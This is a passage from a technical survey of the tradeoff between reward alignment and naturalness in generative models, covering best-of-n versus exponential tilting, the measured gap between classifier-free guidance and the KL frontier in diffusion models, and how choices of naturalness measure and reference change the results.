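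$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Many researchers used this formula as the exact divergence of best-of-$n$ in all cases. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large $n$ is, the worst that best-of-$n$ can do is return the better output every time, at a cost of log 2, while the formula grows without limit. The same thing happens with the 25% base model:

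| n | Compliance | Actual KL (nats) | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.8% | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 68.4% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 90.0% | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 99.0% | 1.32 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 100.0% | 1.39 | 3.17 |

Anyone who used the formula here would place best-of-$n$ well inside a frontier that it is actually on.

The formula is accurate if all outputs have different rewards and the same output is unlikely to come up twice among the $n$ draws. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no output has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With $\delta$ at one in a billion and $n=1{,}000$, this bound is about 0.002 nats. Long texts are usually at least this improbable. But the formula is still wrong for a yes-or-no reward, because all compliant texts get the same reward, however improbable each one is.

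Best-of-$n$ multiplies an output's base probability by $nu^{n-1}$, while the tilt multiplies it by $e^{r/\lambda}/Z_\lambda$. These factors agree for every output only if the reward is a constant plus a multiple of $\log u$. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that when rewards never tie, this is the only case in which best-of-$n$ is exactly optimal for a single draw. In this case, rewards cluster just below a maximum and become exponentially rarer further down. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite an earlier result that best-of-$n$ cannot reach the frontier for any finite $n$. This case and the yes-or-no case are exceptions, so that result can't hold for every reward.

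With normally distributed rewards, best-of-$n$ is close but not optimal:

| n | Gain (standard deviations) | KL of best-of-n (nats) | Least KL for the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 3.14 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 5.25 |

In each row, the gain is more than 90% of the tilt's gain at the same divergence. Mroueh gives a general bound on how far best-of-$n$ can be from the tilt when rewards lie between $-M$ and $M$, but the bound contains the factor $e^{2M/\lambda}-1$, which is very large when $\lambda$ is small.

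For long outputs, the two methods become more alike. Yang and colleagues study a model that writes $m$ tokens independently, with a reward that sums a score for each token. They allow $\delta$ nats of divergence per token and set $n=e^{m\delta}$. As $m$ grows, the KL divergence between best-of-$n$ and the tilt, divided by $m$, goes to zero.

Tokens in real text depend on one another, so Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to Markov sources, in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The reward must still be a sum of local scores, such as a penalty for each repetition, so the extension doesn't cover a reward for whether an essay as a whole answers the question. Both theorems concern divergence per token, so the total divergence between best-of-$n$ and the tilt could keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the text.

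The number of draws is a more practical problem. At 0.1 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens needs $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, draws. Best-of-$n$ is therefore often more useful as a benchmark than as a product. Its effectiveness also depends critically on the quality of the learned reward used for selection, as Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*.

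### Other references and other divergences

All these figures measure distance from the base model, whose output differs from what people write. For the editor's 100-word summaries, raising the base model's compliance from 25% to the human rate of 90% requires at least 0.95 nats of divergence from the base model, but it also removes the entire 1.19 nats of divergence between the model and people.

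A system can also be exactly on the frontier and still have the base model's faults, because the tilt preserves everything about the base model that the reward doesn't measure. If the base model often draws hands with six fingers and the reward checks only the spelling of signs, the tilted model can still draw six fingers.

The shape of the frontier also depends on using KL divergence. In *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020) compare many divergences and find that the square-root rule for small changes holds for a broad family of smooth ones, including KL. But for total variation, the gain is proportional to the budget from the start. In the yes-or-no case, going from 25% to 50% compliance takes 0.25 in total variation, and so does going from 75% to 100%.

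With a graded reward, the best system also changes. For a given total variation, the average reward is highest when the system moves probability from the worst outputs to the single best one. Suppose that output has a base probability of one in a billion and the system now returns it 10% of the time. The total variation is only 0.1, but the KL divergence is at least 1.75 nats, more than is needed to take the bakery model from 25% correct signs to 100%.

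## How close does guided image sampling come to the limit?

Classifier-free guidance is the usual way to make a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely, and it needs no reward model or further training. At every denoising step, it steers the image toward an exponential tilt of the model's ordinary output. This tilted distribution has the most adherence possible for its KL divergence from the ordinary output, but the finished images don't follow it. Metzer and colleagues estimated the best achievable tradeoff between adherence and KL divergence for several image models and found that standard guidance falls well short of it. For one model's zebra images at a moderate guidance setting, the KL divergence from its unguided zebra images was at least 10.1 nats, although 3.9 nats would have been enough for the same gain in adherence.

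### Two predictions and their difference

At each step, the network estimates the clean image twice, once with the prompt ($\hat x_c$) and once without it ($\hat x$). The sampler then proceeds as if the estimate had been

$$\hat x_s = \hat x_c + s\,(\hat x_c - \hat x).$$

The difference in brackets is what the prompt adds, such as slightly stronger stripes on an animal that could still become a horse or a zebra. The guidance scale $s$ sets how much to exaggerate it. At $s=0$ the model samples as it ordinarily would for the prompt. (Many papers and programs use $w=1+s$ instead, so that ordinary sampling has $w=1$.)

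An estimate of the clean image also gives the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Let $p_c$ be the distribution of noisy images for the prompt, at some fixed noise level, and $p$ the distribution without a prompt. The combined estimate then gives the direction for

$$p_s(y) \propto p_c(y)\,e^{sT(y)}, \qquad T(y) = \log\frac{p_c(y)}{p(y)}.$$

This is the exponential tilt with $p_c$ as the base model, $T$ as the reward and $\lambda = 1/s$. The reward is the model's implicit classifier, which scores how clearly an image matches the prompt.

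Suppose images differ only in how stripy they are, measured by $y$. Across all images, $y$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. For the prompt "zebra", it is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1. Then $T(y) = y - \tfrac12$, and the tilt is a normal distribution with mean $1+s$.

| Guidance scale s | Mean stripiness | Alignment gain (nats) | KL from ordinary zebras (nats) |
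|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 |

The alignment gain is the rise in the average of $T$, and Metzer and colleagues call the KL divergence the perception cost. Along any model's frontier, a small further gain in alignment increases the divergence by $s$ times as much, where $s$ is the guidance scale. The guidance scale is therefore the inverse of the exchange rate $\lambda$.

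### Finding the frontier without the probabilities

Nobody can compute $p_c$ or $p$ for a real image, so Metzer and colleagues use a result from information theory that needs only the two estimates. As the noise falls, the two distributions become easier to tell apart, at a rate that depends on how much the estimates disagree. With $\gamma = 1/\sigma^2$ for noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\Gamma$ for the level where the calculation stops,

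$$\log \mathbb{E}_{p_c}\!\left[e^{sT}\right] = \frac{s(1+s)}{2}\int_0^{\Gamma} \mathbb{E}_{p_s}\|\hat x_c - \hat x\|^2\, d\gamma .$$

The left side is the function $\psi$ in Lam's formulas, so its slope gives both the gain in following instructions and the loss of naturalness. To average over the tilt, Metzer and colleagues fix the noise level and repeatedly nudge noisy images in the guided direction, adding a little noise each time. After enough nudges, the images should follow the tilt at that level. They do this separately for each noise level and guidance scale.

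The measurements stop at $\sigma \approx 3$, where the noise is about three times as large as the variation in the model's internal representation of images. Below that, small errors in the trained network become hard to distinguish from real differences. DiT-XL/2 generates images of a requested ImageNet class. At this cutoff, its implicit classifier picks the right class out of ten 58% of the time, and with less noise it reaches 91%. The measurements therefore cover the content and layout of a picture much better than its fine texture, and small artefacts barely affect them.

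### Why the sampler misses the tilt

In the stripiness example, guided sampling produces the tilted distribution exactly. In general it doesn't, because the formula tilts the noisy distribution separately at each noise level, which is different from tilting the clean distribution and then adding noise. The tilted distributions are therefore not stages of a single denoising process, and a sampler that follows them from high noise to low doesn't produce the tilted distribution of clean images.

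Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, show this with two overlapping clusters of points, one for each class. Tilting the clean data mostly removes points from the overlap and hardly moves the clusters' centres. Guided sampling pushes the clusters much farther apart. At $w=5$ the clusters are also too narrow, and some points land where the data almost never do. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) found a mismatch at every guidance strength above zero in masked diffusion, which generates sequences of symbols by filling in blanks. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) describes an earlier proof that strong guidance pushes samples to the edge of a class, where a small network error can carry them outside it. The paper argues that this happens only to classes on the outer surface of the data.

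To measure how much divergence this wastes, Metzer and colleagues first compare whole sampling paths. Their sampler adds random noise at each step, so the guided and unguided versions differ only by the correction $s(\hat x_c - \hat x)$. The KL divergence between their paths is $s^2/2$ times the squared distance between the two estimates, summed along the guided path. An ordinary run already computes both estimates, so measuring this divergence takes no extra work.

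But the path cost includes the route to an image, and a user sees only the image. Theorem 3 separates the two:

$$\underbrace{C_Q(s)}_{\text{path cost}} = \underbrace{C(s^*)}_{\text{least possible cost}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{s^*})}_{\text{excess in the images}} + \underbrace{S_s}_{\text{excess in the route}}$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of the sampler's images at the cutoff, and $s^*$ is the scale at which the tilt has the same gain as the sampler. All three terms on the right are at least zero, so no sampler of this kind can do better than the frontier.

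The route term, or slack, is hard to compute exactly. Metzer and colleagues take the images that the sampler reached, add noise back step by step to create random alternative routes to them, and compare the disagreement along those routes with the disagreement along the sampler's own. With a limited number of routes, this overestimates the slack on average. Subtracting it from the path cost then makes the images look cheaper than they are, so any error favours the sampler. (Samplers that add no noise obey the same frontier, but this method can't measure their cost.)

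### The measured gap

For DiT-XL/2's zebras, guidance was off the frontier at every scale where Metzer and colleagues bounded the slack. The images had a cost of at least 10.1 nats at $s=2$, where the minimum was 3.9, and at least 43 nats at $s=4$, where the minimum was 11. The path costs of all ten ImageNet classes they examined were also beyond the frontier. Slack may explain part of that excess, but up to $s=2$ it can't explain all of it, because the cost of the images themselves was clearly above the minimum in every class. At $s=4$, the results vary by class. For two breeds of cat, excess in the images accounts for more than 80% of the distance from the frontier, while for volcanoes, coral reefs and football helmets the bound is too loose to show any excess in the images.

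The result also holds for FLUX.2 4B, a more recent text-to-image model. With a prompt for a zebra in a snowy forest, excess in the images made up 60% to 80% of the distance at every scale up to $s=8$.

Alignment is much easier to improve for some requests than for others. DiT-XL/2's goldfish images gained their typical features with little divergence, whereas its coral reef images became more aligned slowly, mostly by showing more coral. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image model, "a dog in space" gained more than "a dog" for the same divergence. Metzer and colleagues suggest that an unusual scene leaves more room for improvement. But more detailed prompts don't always gain more. When they added clauses to a prompt about a zebra, the longer versions generally gained more in FLUX.2 4B but mostly less in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

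The researchers were surprised that FLUX.2 4B gained more alignment than the larger 9B version for a given departure from unguided output. The smaller model put its zebras in natural surroundings while the larger one put them on plain white backgrounds, and the researchers suspect the curves reflect this difference. But each curve measures departure from that model's own unguided output, so comparing the curves can't show which model is closer to real photographs.

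Two checks with outside data support the measurements. The first, the classifier test, used 300 real photographs with known labels. The second used DINOv2, a separate image-recognition network, to compare guided and unguided pictures from DiT-XL/2. The distance between them grew with every increase in guidance in all 100 classes tested.

### What guidance does to variety

Metzer and colleagues also ask how much of the model's promptless output distribution $p$ a guided distribution $q$ still covers. They define the coverage loss as $V = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ and the coverage index as $e^{-V}$. If $q$ keeps only one part of $p$ and leaves the relative probabilities within it unchanged, the index equals the share of $p$'s probability in that part.

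For any distribution $q$, the log-ratio $\log(q/p)$ is $\log(q/p_c)$ plus $T$. Averaging over $q$ gives

$$V = V_0 + \text{gain} + \text{cost},$$

where $V_0$ is the loss due to the prompt itself, before any guidance. In the stripiness example at $s=2$, guidance removes 2 + 2 = 4 nats, which leaves $e^{-4}$, or about 2%, of the coverage that the prompt allowed. A better sampler can reduce the cost, but even at zero cost, each nat of alignment would remove a nat of coverage.

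The lost variety can include valid pictures. In one of their artificial examples, a class has one large cluster and three small ones, and the small ones together make up 30% of the class. The exact tilt, which is the best possible method for raising $T$, reduces that share to 8% at $s=1$ and 0.3% at $s=3$.

Across 100 ImageNet classes, the index agreed moderately well with the Vendi score, the measure of diversity used in the prompt-length experiments. Their rank correlation was 0.60 to 0.63 before guidance. For the loss of diversity due to guidance, the correlation was 0.75 to 0.79 under the ideal tilt and 0.46 to 0.53 under the actual sampler. The index tracked the decline much better within a class. In 28 of 30 classes, it ranked the guidance scales in the same order as the Vendi score. The loss was easy to see in images from FLUX.2 4B. Pictures of a distant house still showed different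 buildings and framing at $w=13$, but pictures of a corgi on a bicycle in space all showed the same pose by $w=6.25$.

The loss before guidance, $V_0$, measures how specific a prompt is. Metzer and colleagues tested this in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ladders, which are series of increasingly detailed prompts. They also counted matching pictures in COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. One ladder began as follows.

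| "A photo of ..." | Share of COCO images | Negative log of share | Coverage loss $V_0$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| an animal | 20% | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| a dog | 4.4% | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| a golden retriever | 0.025% | 8.3 | 11.3 |

Over 41 prompts, a line fitted to the loss against the negative log of the share of matching photographs had a slope of 0.91. The slope would be 1 if sampling simply selected matching pictures. Halving the number of matching photographs therefore added about 0.63 nats to the loss. The line was also about 2.6 nats higher than selection alone would give, which the paper attributes to the model's training images being a broader collection than COCO. Some prompts did not fit the line, including a red double-decker bus in London, which lost 15.0 nats, ten more than the negative log of its share. Most of this loss is not a defect, because someone who asks for a golden retriever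 wants the other photographs excluded.

### Does stronger alignment always cost naturalness?

Metzer and colleagues write that "Stronger prompt alignment always costs naturalness". This holds because they measure naturalness against $p_c$, the model's own output for the prompt, so any change from it counts as a loss. Their claim does not show whether $p_c$ looks like real photographs.

The theory assumes exact denoisers, whose estimates are the true average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. In that case, $p_c$ would be the distribution of real images for the prompt, so unguided sampling would be perfect and guidance could only make the images less natural.

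*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how far guidance could push samples from the data. The data for the prompt form two clusters, centred at −3 and 3, each with standard deviation 1, and the promptless model is a single normal distribution centred at 0. With $w=3$, the paper's exact formula puts the typical sample about 8.1 from zero, five standard deviations beyond the centre of its cluster.

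Real image models often improve with guidance, which is strong evidence that their denoisers are not exact. *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) compared generators that use different image representations. Guidance lowered the FID from 43.60 to 8.70 for one that produces pixels and from 15.98 to 3.19 for one that uses a standard compressed form, but a generator of DINOv2 features had its best FID without guidance. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the best constant setting was only $w=1.5$ for DiT-XL/2 and $w=1.4$ for EDM2-S, another model of ImageNet classes. A small amount of guidance thus moves these models away from their own distribution and closer to real photographs.

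Part of this improvement may have little to do with the prompt. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that a model's promptless images are usually much worse than its prompted ones. The score $T$ is high for any image that is common with the prompt and rare without it, so an image may score well for its crisp detail as well as for showing zebras. Autoguidance avoids this ambiguity by replacing the promptless estimate with one from a weaker model given the same prompt. According to figures collected in *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025), autoguidance gave EDM2-S an FID of 1.34, compared with 1.68 for ordinary guidance restricted to a range of noise levels and about 2.57 with no guidance. Exaggerating the difference between a better model and a worse one can evidently correct errors without exaggerating the prompt's effect.

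Some of Metzer and colleagues' results still hold if the denoisers are inexact. The tilt is optimal for any pair of distributions, and the formula for the path cost depends only on the estimates the sampler used. The estimated frontier and the separation of image from route are weaker because both rely on exact denoisers.

They tested the effect on artificial data with known answers. When one fully trained network supplied both estimates, as in DiT-XL/2 and Stable Diffusion, the estimated divergence stayed within 0.07 nats of the value from exact denoisers. With two separate networks it could be up to 4 nats too high, and with barely trained networks it was too high by 44% or more. An error of 0.07 nats would barely change the zebra gap of 6.2 nats at $s=2$. But the artificial data had at most 1,024 dimensions, while DiT-XL/2 works with 4,096 on much more complicated data, so the exact size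 of the gap is uncertain.

### Guidance that improves both

Some of the loss comes from using the same guidance scale at every step. Interval guidance is a simple alternative that applies guidance only at intermediate noise levels. Chen and colleagues instead learn a separate scale for each step to bring the sampler's output closer to the tilt of the clean data. They report each method at the setting with its lowest FID. Accuracy is the share of generated images that a classifier assigns to the requested class, and recall is the share of real images within the range of the generated ones.

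| Model | Guidance | FID | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | Constant | 5.79 | 84.9% | 0.704 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Interval | 5.33 | 85.2% | 0.715 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Learned | 5.29 | 85.7% | 0.691 |
| EDM2-S | Constant | 5.27 | 88.6% | 0.717 |
| EDM2-S | Interval | 4.81 | 89.6% | 0.747 |
| EDM2-S | Learned | 4.83 | 90.1% | 0.743 |

Interval guidance beats constant guidance on all three measures for both models without changing the networks, so the part of the loss it recovers was due to the algorithm. The learned scales raise accuracy further, though they reduce recall for DiT-XL/2. Chen and colleagues found that strong early guidance can give a picture the wrong structure, which later steps don't repair. Their learned schedule avoided this by starting with weak guidance.

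*Opening the Black Box of Classifier-Free Guidance via Information Bottleneck* (2026) sets the start of guidance by comparing the lengths of the prompted and promptless scores, the vectors that point toward more probable images. In a third ImageNet model, this method beat interval guidance on both FID (4.98 against 5.18) and Inception Score (298 against 284), which rewards images that are easy to classify and spread over many classes. *C$^2$FG* (2026) varies the guidance scale during sampling and reports the best FID and the best match to the prompt among the methods it compared on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

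Other methods change the direction of guidance or the starting noise. *TCFG* (2025) removes the part of the promptless estimate that conflicts with the prompted one, which improved DiT's FID and recall but slightly lowered its Inception Score. *SPARKE* (2025) adds a term that favours variety among images for similar prompts, which kept images diverse at high guidance scales. *Initialization is Half the Battle* changes the starting noise, which raised the Vendi score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 2.505 to 2.593.

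These comparisons don't show how much of the gap to the frontier each method closes, because FID measures distance from real photographs, while the frontier is based on the model's own output. Metzer and colleagues measured a few alternatives on their own scale. In FLUX.2, adaptive projected guidance, which alters the guidance correction to prevent oversaturated colours, gained about 20% to 30% more alignment than standard guidance at the same path cost. In six DiT-XL/2 classes it gained only 5% more on average, ranging from 19% more for hourglasses to 15% less for volcanoes. Another method, annealing guidance, gained 52% more for hooks but 18% less for football helmets. For clogs, adaptive projected guidance gained the most of four methods in the range of path costs they highlighted, but the estimated frontier was still far above it.

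## Does the answer depend on how naturalness is measured?

Yes, and changing the measure sometimes reverses the answer. A model that produces flawless pictures with almost no variety does perfectly when each picture is rated on its own, but poorly on a divergence, which compares the whole distribution of its pictures with a reference distribution. The choice of reference matters just as much. In one FID calculation, reward fine-tuning tripled an image model's distance from real photographs, but the distance grew by little more than half when photographs that score highly on the same reward were given more weight.

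### Realism and variety

Suppose the reference holds four photographs, each with probability ¼, and a model always returns the same one. Every output is a genuine photograph, so per-output realism is perfect, but the KL divergence is log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats and the total variation is 0.75. The ideal judge would correctly identify whether a picture came from the model or the reference 87.5% of the time, but only because it already knows which photograph the model returns. Anyone else would learn nothing from the first picture but would easily recognize the model by the tenth identical one, since ten random draws from the reference have only a 1 in 262,144 chance of all matching.

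Researchers often report realism and variety separately, as precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. A model that always produces the same real photograph has perfect precision and very low recall.

In *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) measured realism, diversity and consistency with the prompt for four versions of Stable Diffusion, using captions of everyday photographs as prompts. They varied the guidance scale and also tried filtering, which keeps only the images that a separate network rates as the best match to the prompt. A vision model checked consistency by answering questions about each picture. Realism and consistency tended to rise together,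 while diversity fell. Most of the gain in consistency came from raising the guidance scale from about 1 to 3. Above 7.5, realism mostly stopped improving, and in several models it eventually got worse.

So the plots show hardly any tradeoff between consistency and realism for these models, but a clear one between consistency and diversity. The models are old, but Metzer and colleagues' coverage index fell in the same way for FLUX.2. Neither plot identifies a hard limit, because each shows only the best of the systems tested.

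### Likelihood can reward repetition

A tempting way to score naturalness is to ask how probable a system's outputs are under the reference $p$. The definition of KL divergence shows what this measures. Write $H(q) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log q]$ for the entropy of the system's outputs, which is larger when they are more varied. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p] = -H(q) - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p],$$

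and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] = -\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - H(q).$$

Average log-likelihood goes up when the divergence falls, as it should, but it also goes up when variety falls. In their paper on restoration, Blau and Michaeli print the last term as $+H$ and conclude that a small KL divergence indicates both high average quality and large diversity. The sign is wrong. In the example of the four photographs, a perfectly natural system has zero divergence and an entropy of 1.39 nats, so the printed formula gives an average log-probability of +1.39, which is impossible because the logarithm of a probability can't be above zero. Their theorems don't use this formula.

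If four photographs are equally likely, every system that returns only those photographs gets a likelihood score of −1.39, however repetitive it is. If their probabilities are instead 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a system that matches them exactly scores −1.28, and one that always returns the most common photograph scores −0.92. The repetitive system gets the better score even though its KL divergence from the true probabilities is 0.92 nats, compared with 0 for the exact match.

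Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads slightly more often than tails. The most probable long sequence is all heads, but that result would make anyone suspect a fault. Some researchers have instead asked for a typical log-probability, close to the average for genuine samples. This also fails, because all sequences of fair coin tosses of a given length have the same probability, so all heads counts as typical.

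Fine-tuning can make this weakness obvious in a model's output. In *GuidanceNFT*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model of text, using the log-likelihood of its output under GPT-2 large, an older language model, as the reward. An existing fine-tuning method, NFT, made the model repeat a phrase about children's health care. The repetitive text had an excellent perplexity (the exponential of log-perplexity) of 1.56, but its entropy was 2.06 nats, equivalent to about eight equally likely choices. Text from their modified method had a much worse perplexity of 16.40, but its entropy was 5.14 nats, equivalent to about 170 choices, and it read like ordinary prose.

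The translation experiments of Flamich and colleagues also scored naturalness by log-perplexity, so very repetitive German would have looked more natural there too.

### Natural compared with what?

In the bakery sign example, how natural a system looks depends heavily on the reference. Suppose 90% of real street photographs with a BAKERY sign show the street, 10% are close-ups of the sign on a wall, and none have a garbled sign. The table gives the total variation distance between each system and four possible references.

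| Reference | Base model | Tuned model | Base model, all garbled signs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All street photographs | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Street photographs with a BAKERY sign | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| The base model's own outputs | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Street photographs with a BAKERY sign, reweighted toward high reward | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0 |

If naturalness is measured against all street photographs, every system fails because it included the sign that the user asked for. Measuring translations against monolingual text causes a milder version of this problem. If the reference is photographs that match the instruction, the base and tuned models are equally unnatural, the base model because of its spelling and the tuned model because of its walls, and discarding images with garbled signs greatly improves naturalness. If the reference is the base model, discarding those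 images lowers measured naturalness, because the base model's misspellings count as natural.

In the last row, the reference is still made of real photographs, but each is weighted according to its reward. Suppose the text-reading program scores close-ups slightly higher than signs in a street. Strong enough reweighting can raise the share of close-ups from 10% to 80%, and the tuned model's walls then look almost perfectly natural. The table uses the most favourable reweighting strength for each system. The base model gains nothing, because reweighting real photographs cannot produce garbled signs.

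### A reference tilted toward high reward

Liu and colleagues use this kind of reference for real models. They argue that ordinary FID penalises reward fine-tuning for succeeding, because fine-tuning is meant to move a model toward higher-scoring images. They scored all 1,281,167 ImageNet training images with PickScore, a network that predicts which images people prefer. For each image $x$ they computed $z(x)$, the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average for its class. They weighted each image by $e^{\kappa z(x)}$, keeping the total weight of every class equal, and compared the weighted set with 10,000 generated images.

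At $\kappa = 0$ this is ordinary FID. The reward-tilted FID is the lowest value over a range of non-negative tilt strengths, with the strength chosen separately for each model. Liu and colleagues tested the image model SiT at two guidance scales, as well as a model trained by Model Guidance, which builds guidance into the network. They compared the fine-tuned versions after 200 training updates, when ordinary NFT performed best.

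| Model | Version | PickScore | Ordinary FID | Tilted FID | Best κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT, no guidance | Pretrained | 19.89 | 11.28 | 11.28 | 0 |
| | NFT | 20.40 | 17.72 | 17.64 | 0.13 |
| | GuidanceNFT | 20.91 | 11.11 | 7.73 | 1.25 |
| SiT, guidance scale w = 1.5 | Pretrained | 20.32 | 4.48 | 4.28 | 0.25 |
| | NFT | 20.65 | 13.64 | 11.58 | 1.00 |
| | GuidanceNFT | 21.11 | 13.93 | 6.76 | 1.74 |
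| Model Guidance | Pretrained | 20.34 | 4.05 | 3.93 | 0.25 |
| | NFT | 20.34 | 30.61 | 30.61 | 0 |
| | GuidanceNFT | 21.02 | 17.52 | 13.30 | 1.50 |

For SiT with guidance, the two fine-tuning methods look equally damaging under ordinary FID but clearly different under tilted FID. GuidanceNFT raises ordinary FID by 9.45 points over the pretrained model, but tilted FID by only 2.48. For SiT without guidance, fine-tuning with GuidanceNFT leaves ordinary FID almost unchanged but improves tilted FID by nearly a third.

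Comparing images with the tilted reference still measures naturalness, because the reference contains only real photographs and distorted images count against a model. For example, NFT with Model Guidance has a very poor ordinary FID, and no amount of tilting helps. GuidanceNFT had a lower FID than NFT at every positive tilt strength in all three settings, so the ranking of the two methods does not come from choosing a different strength for each model.

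Still, tilted FID doesn't count some of the lost naturalness. With a KL penalty, the best possible systems are exponential tilts of the base model. If the base model matched real photographs perfectly, those systems would be tilts of real photographs, and tilted FID would give them scores near zero however far they had moved. (The scores wouldn't be exactly zero, because $z$ rescales the reward separately in each class.) So tilted FID comes closer to measuring how far a system falls short of the frontier than how far it has moved from ordinary photographs. The distance from the frontier is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a training algorithm lost naturalness unnecessarily, but a user who wants ordinary-looking pictures needs to know the distance from ordinary photographs.

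Reporting $\kappa$ next to the score shows how far the tilted reference is from the class's ordinary photographs, a difference the score doesn't count. If scores within a class follow a normal distribution, the KL divergence between the two is $\kappa^2/2$. For GuidanceNFT on guided SiT, $\kappa$ is 1.74, which gives about 1.5 nats. The reference is also much less varied at this strength, because its weights leave the equivalent of about 62 equally weighted photographs per class, out of nearly 1,300.

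### One prompt at a time

FID, like the restoration theorems, pools the outputs from all inputs before comparing them with natural ones. If a model received equal numbers of requests for cats and dogs, and drew perfect dogs for the cat requests and perfect cats for the dog requests, its pooled outputs would still have exactly the right distribution. A conditional measure, which compares the outputs for each prompt with natural outputs for that prompt, would detect the mistake.

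A conditional measure, which compares distributions separately for each prompt, is stricter than a pooled one. For KL divergence and total variation, the pooled divergence can't exceed the average divergence across prompts, because mixing both sets of distributions in the same proportions can hide differences but not create them. So if the output is perfectly natural for each prompt, it is also perfectly natural when pooled.

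*Conditional Perceptual Quality Preserving Image Compression* (2023) applies the idea to a compressed picture of a handwritten 2. Any convincing digit satisfies the pooled measure, even if the decoder produces the wrong one. If the measure is conditioned on the digit's label, the decoder must produce a convincing 2.

The condition can also be the compressed message. Salehkalaibar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff Based on the Conditional-Distribution Perception Measure*, studied this case for an encoder and decoder that share no random numbers. Under squared error, perfect naturalness then adds the same error whether one measures it for the whole sequence or separately for each message. Chen and Khisti state the equality without restricting it to perfect naturalness, provided that the divergence is squared Wasserstein-2 distance. The stricter test can therefore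 add no further error, but in the Gaussian restoration example, passing it raised the added error from 17% to 100%.

With real image models, switching from pooled to conditional measures of diversity can move a system from first place to last. Astolfi and colleagues compared three models, including PerCo, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it with a diffusion model. PerCo had the highest pooled diversity and the lowest conditional diversity of the three. Its reconstructions of many different photographs are about as varied as the photographs, while repeated reconstructions of one photograph all look alike. This is correct behaviour for a compression program, but a model that illustrates short prompts would be giving everyone who entered the same prompt nearly the same picture.

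Stable Diffusion XL's ranking also depended on the measure. It was far from the best available combinations of realism and diversity on the pooled measures, but it had the highest realism on the conditional ones. This comparison is less clean because the two measures used different neural networks to describe the images. Astolfi and colleagues suspect that XL's smooth images lacked fine detail, which the Inception network in the pooled measure is sensitive to.

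The results also depended on the choice of real photographs. With photographs of everyday objects from six regions of the world, and prompts such as "a chair in Africa", the oldest model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, generally had the best combinations of realism and diversity. As realism rose, the differences between regions grew.

### One output at a time

Most people who ask for a picture see one or a few, never the whole distribution. Theis therefore proposes a score for single outputs that doesn't reward the merely probable. The idea is to compare two explanations of an image $x$: that it came from the reference $P$, or that some other process produced it. Since nobody knows which other process, Theis uses a weighted mixture of every distribution that a computer program can describe,

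$$S(x) = \sum_n \pi_n Q_n(x),$$

with larger weights $\pi_n$ for simpler programs. The score, which Theis calls a universal critic, is

$$U(x) = \log_2 S(x) - \log_2 P(x),$$

and a high value means that the image looks unrealistic. A completely flat grey image gets a high value even if $P$ considers it fairly probable, because "make every pixel grey" is such a short program. So does random static.

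If a system's outputs follow $Q$, the average score over a batch of $B$ outputs lies between two bounds:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) - \frac{1}{B}\log_2\frac{1}{\pi_Q} \;\le\; \frac{1}{B}\,\mathbb{E}[U] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

The lower bound holds because $S$ includes $\pi_Q Q$ as one of its terms. The upper bound holds because no other distribution gives $Q$'s outputs a higher average log-probability than $Q$ does. In the example with four photographs, the divergence is 2 bits. If the rule "always return the third photograph" takes 10 bits to describe, the lower bound for a single output is −8 bits, which guarantees nothing. The bound rises to 1 bit per output with ten outputs and 1.9 with a hundred. The critic thus behaves like a score for single images on small batches and like KL divergence on large ones.

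Theis argues that this is a better model of human observers than either extreme. A score that rates each image separately would pass the same photograph a thousand times, while a divergence assumes an observer who has seen infinitely many examples. People are somewhere in between. They would soon notice one repeated photograph, but they could never tell that a model was choosing at random from a million memorised ones. The universal critic wouldn't detect this from a single output either, which Theis considers correct.

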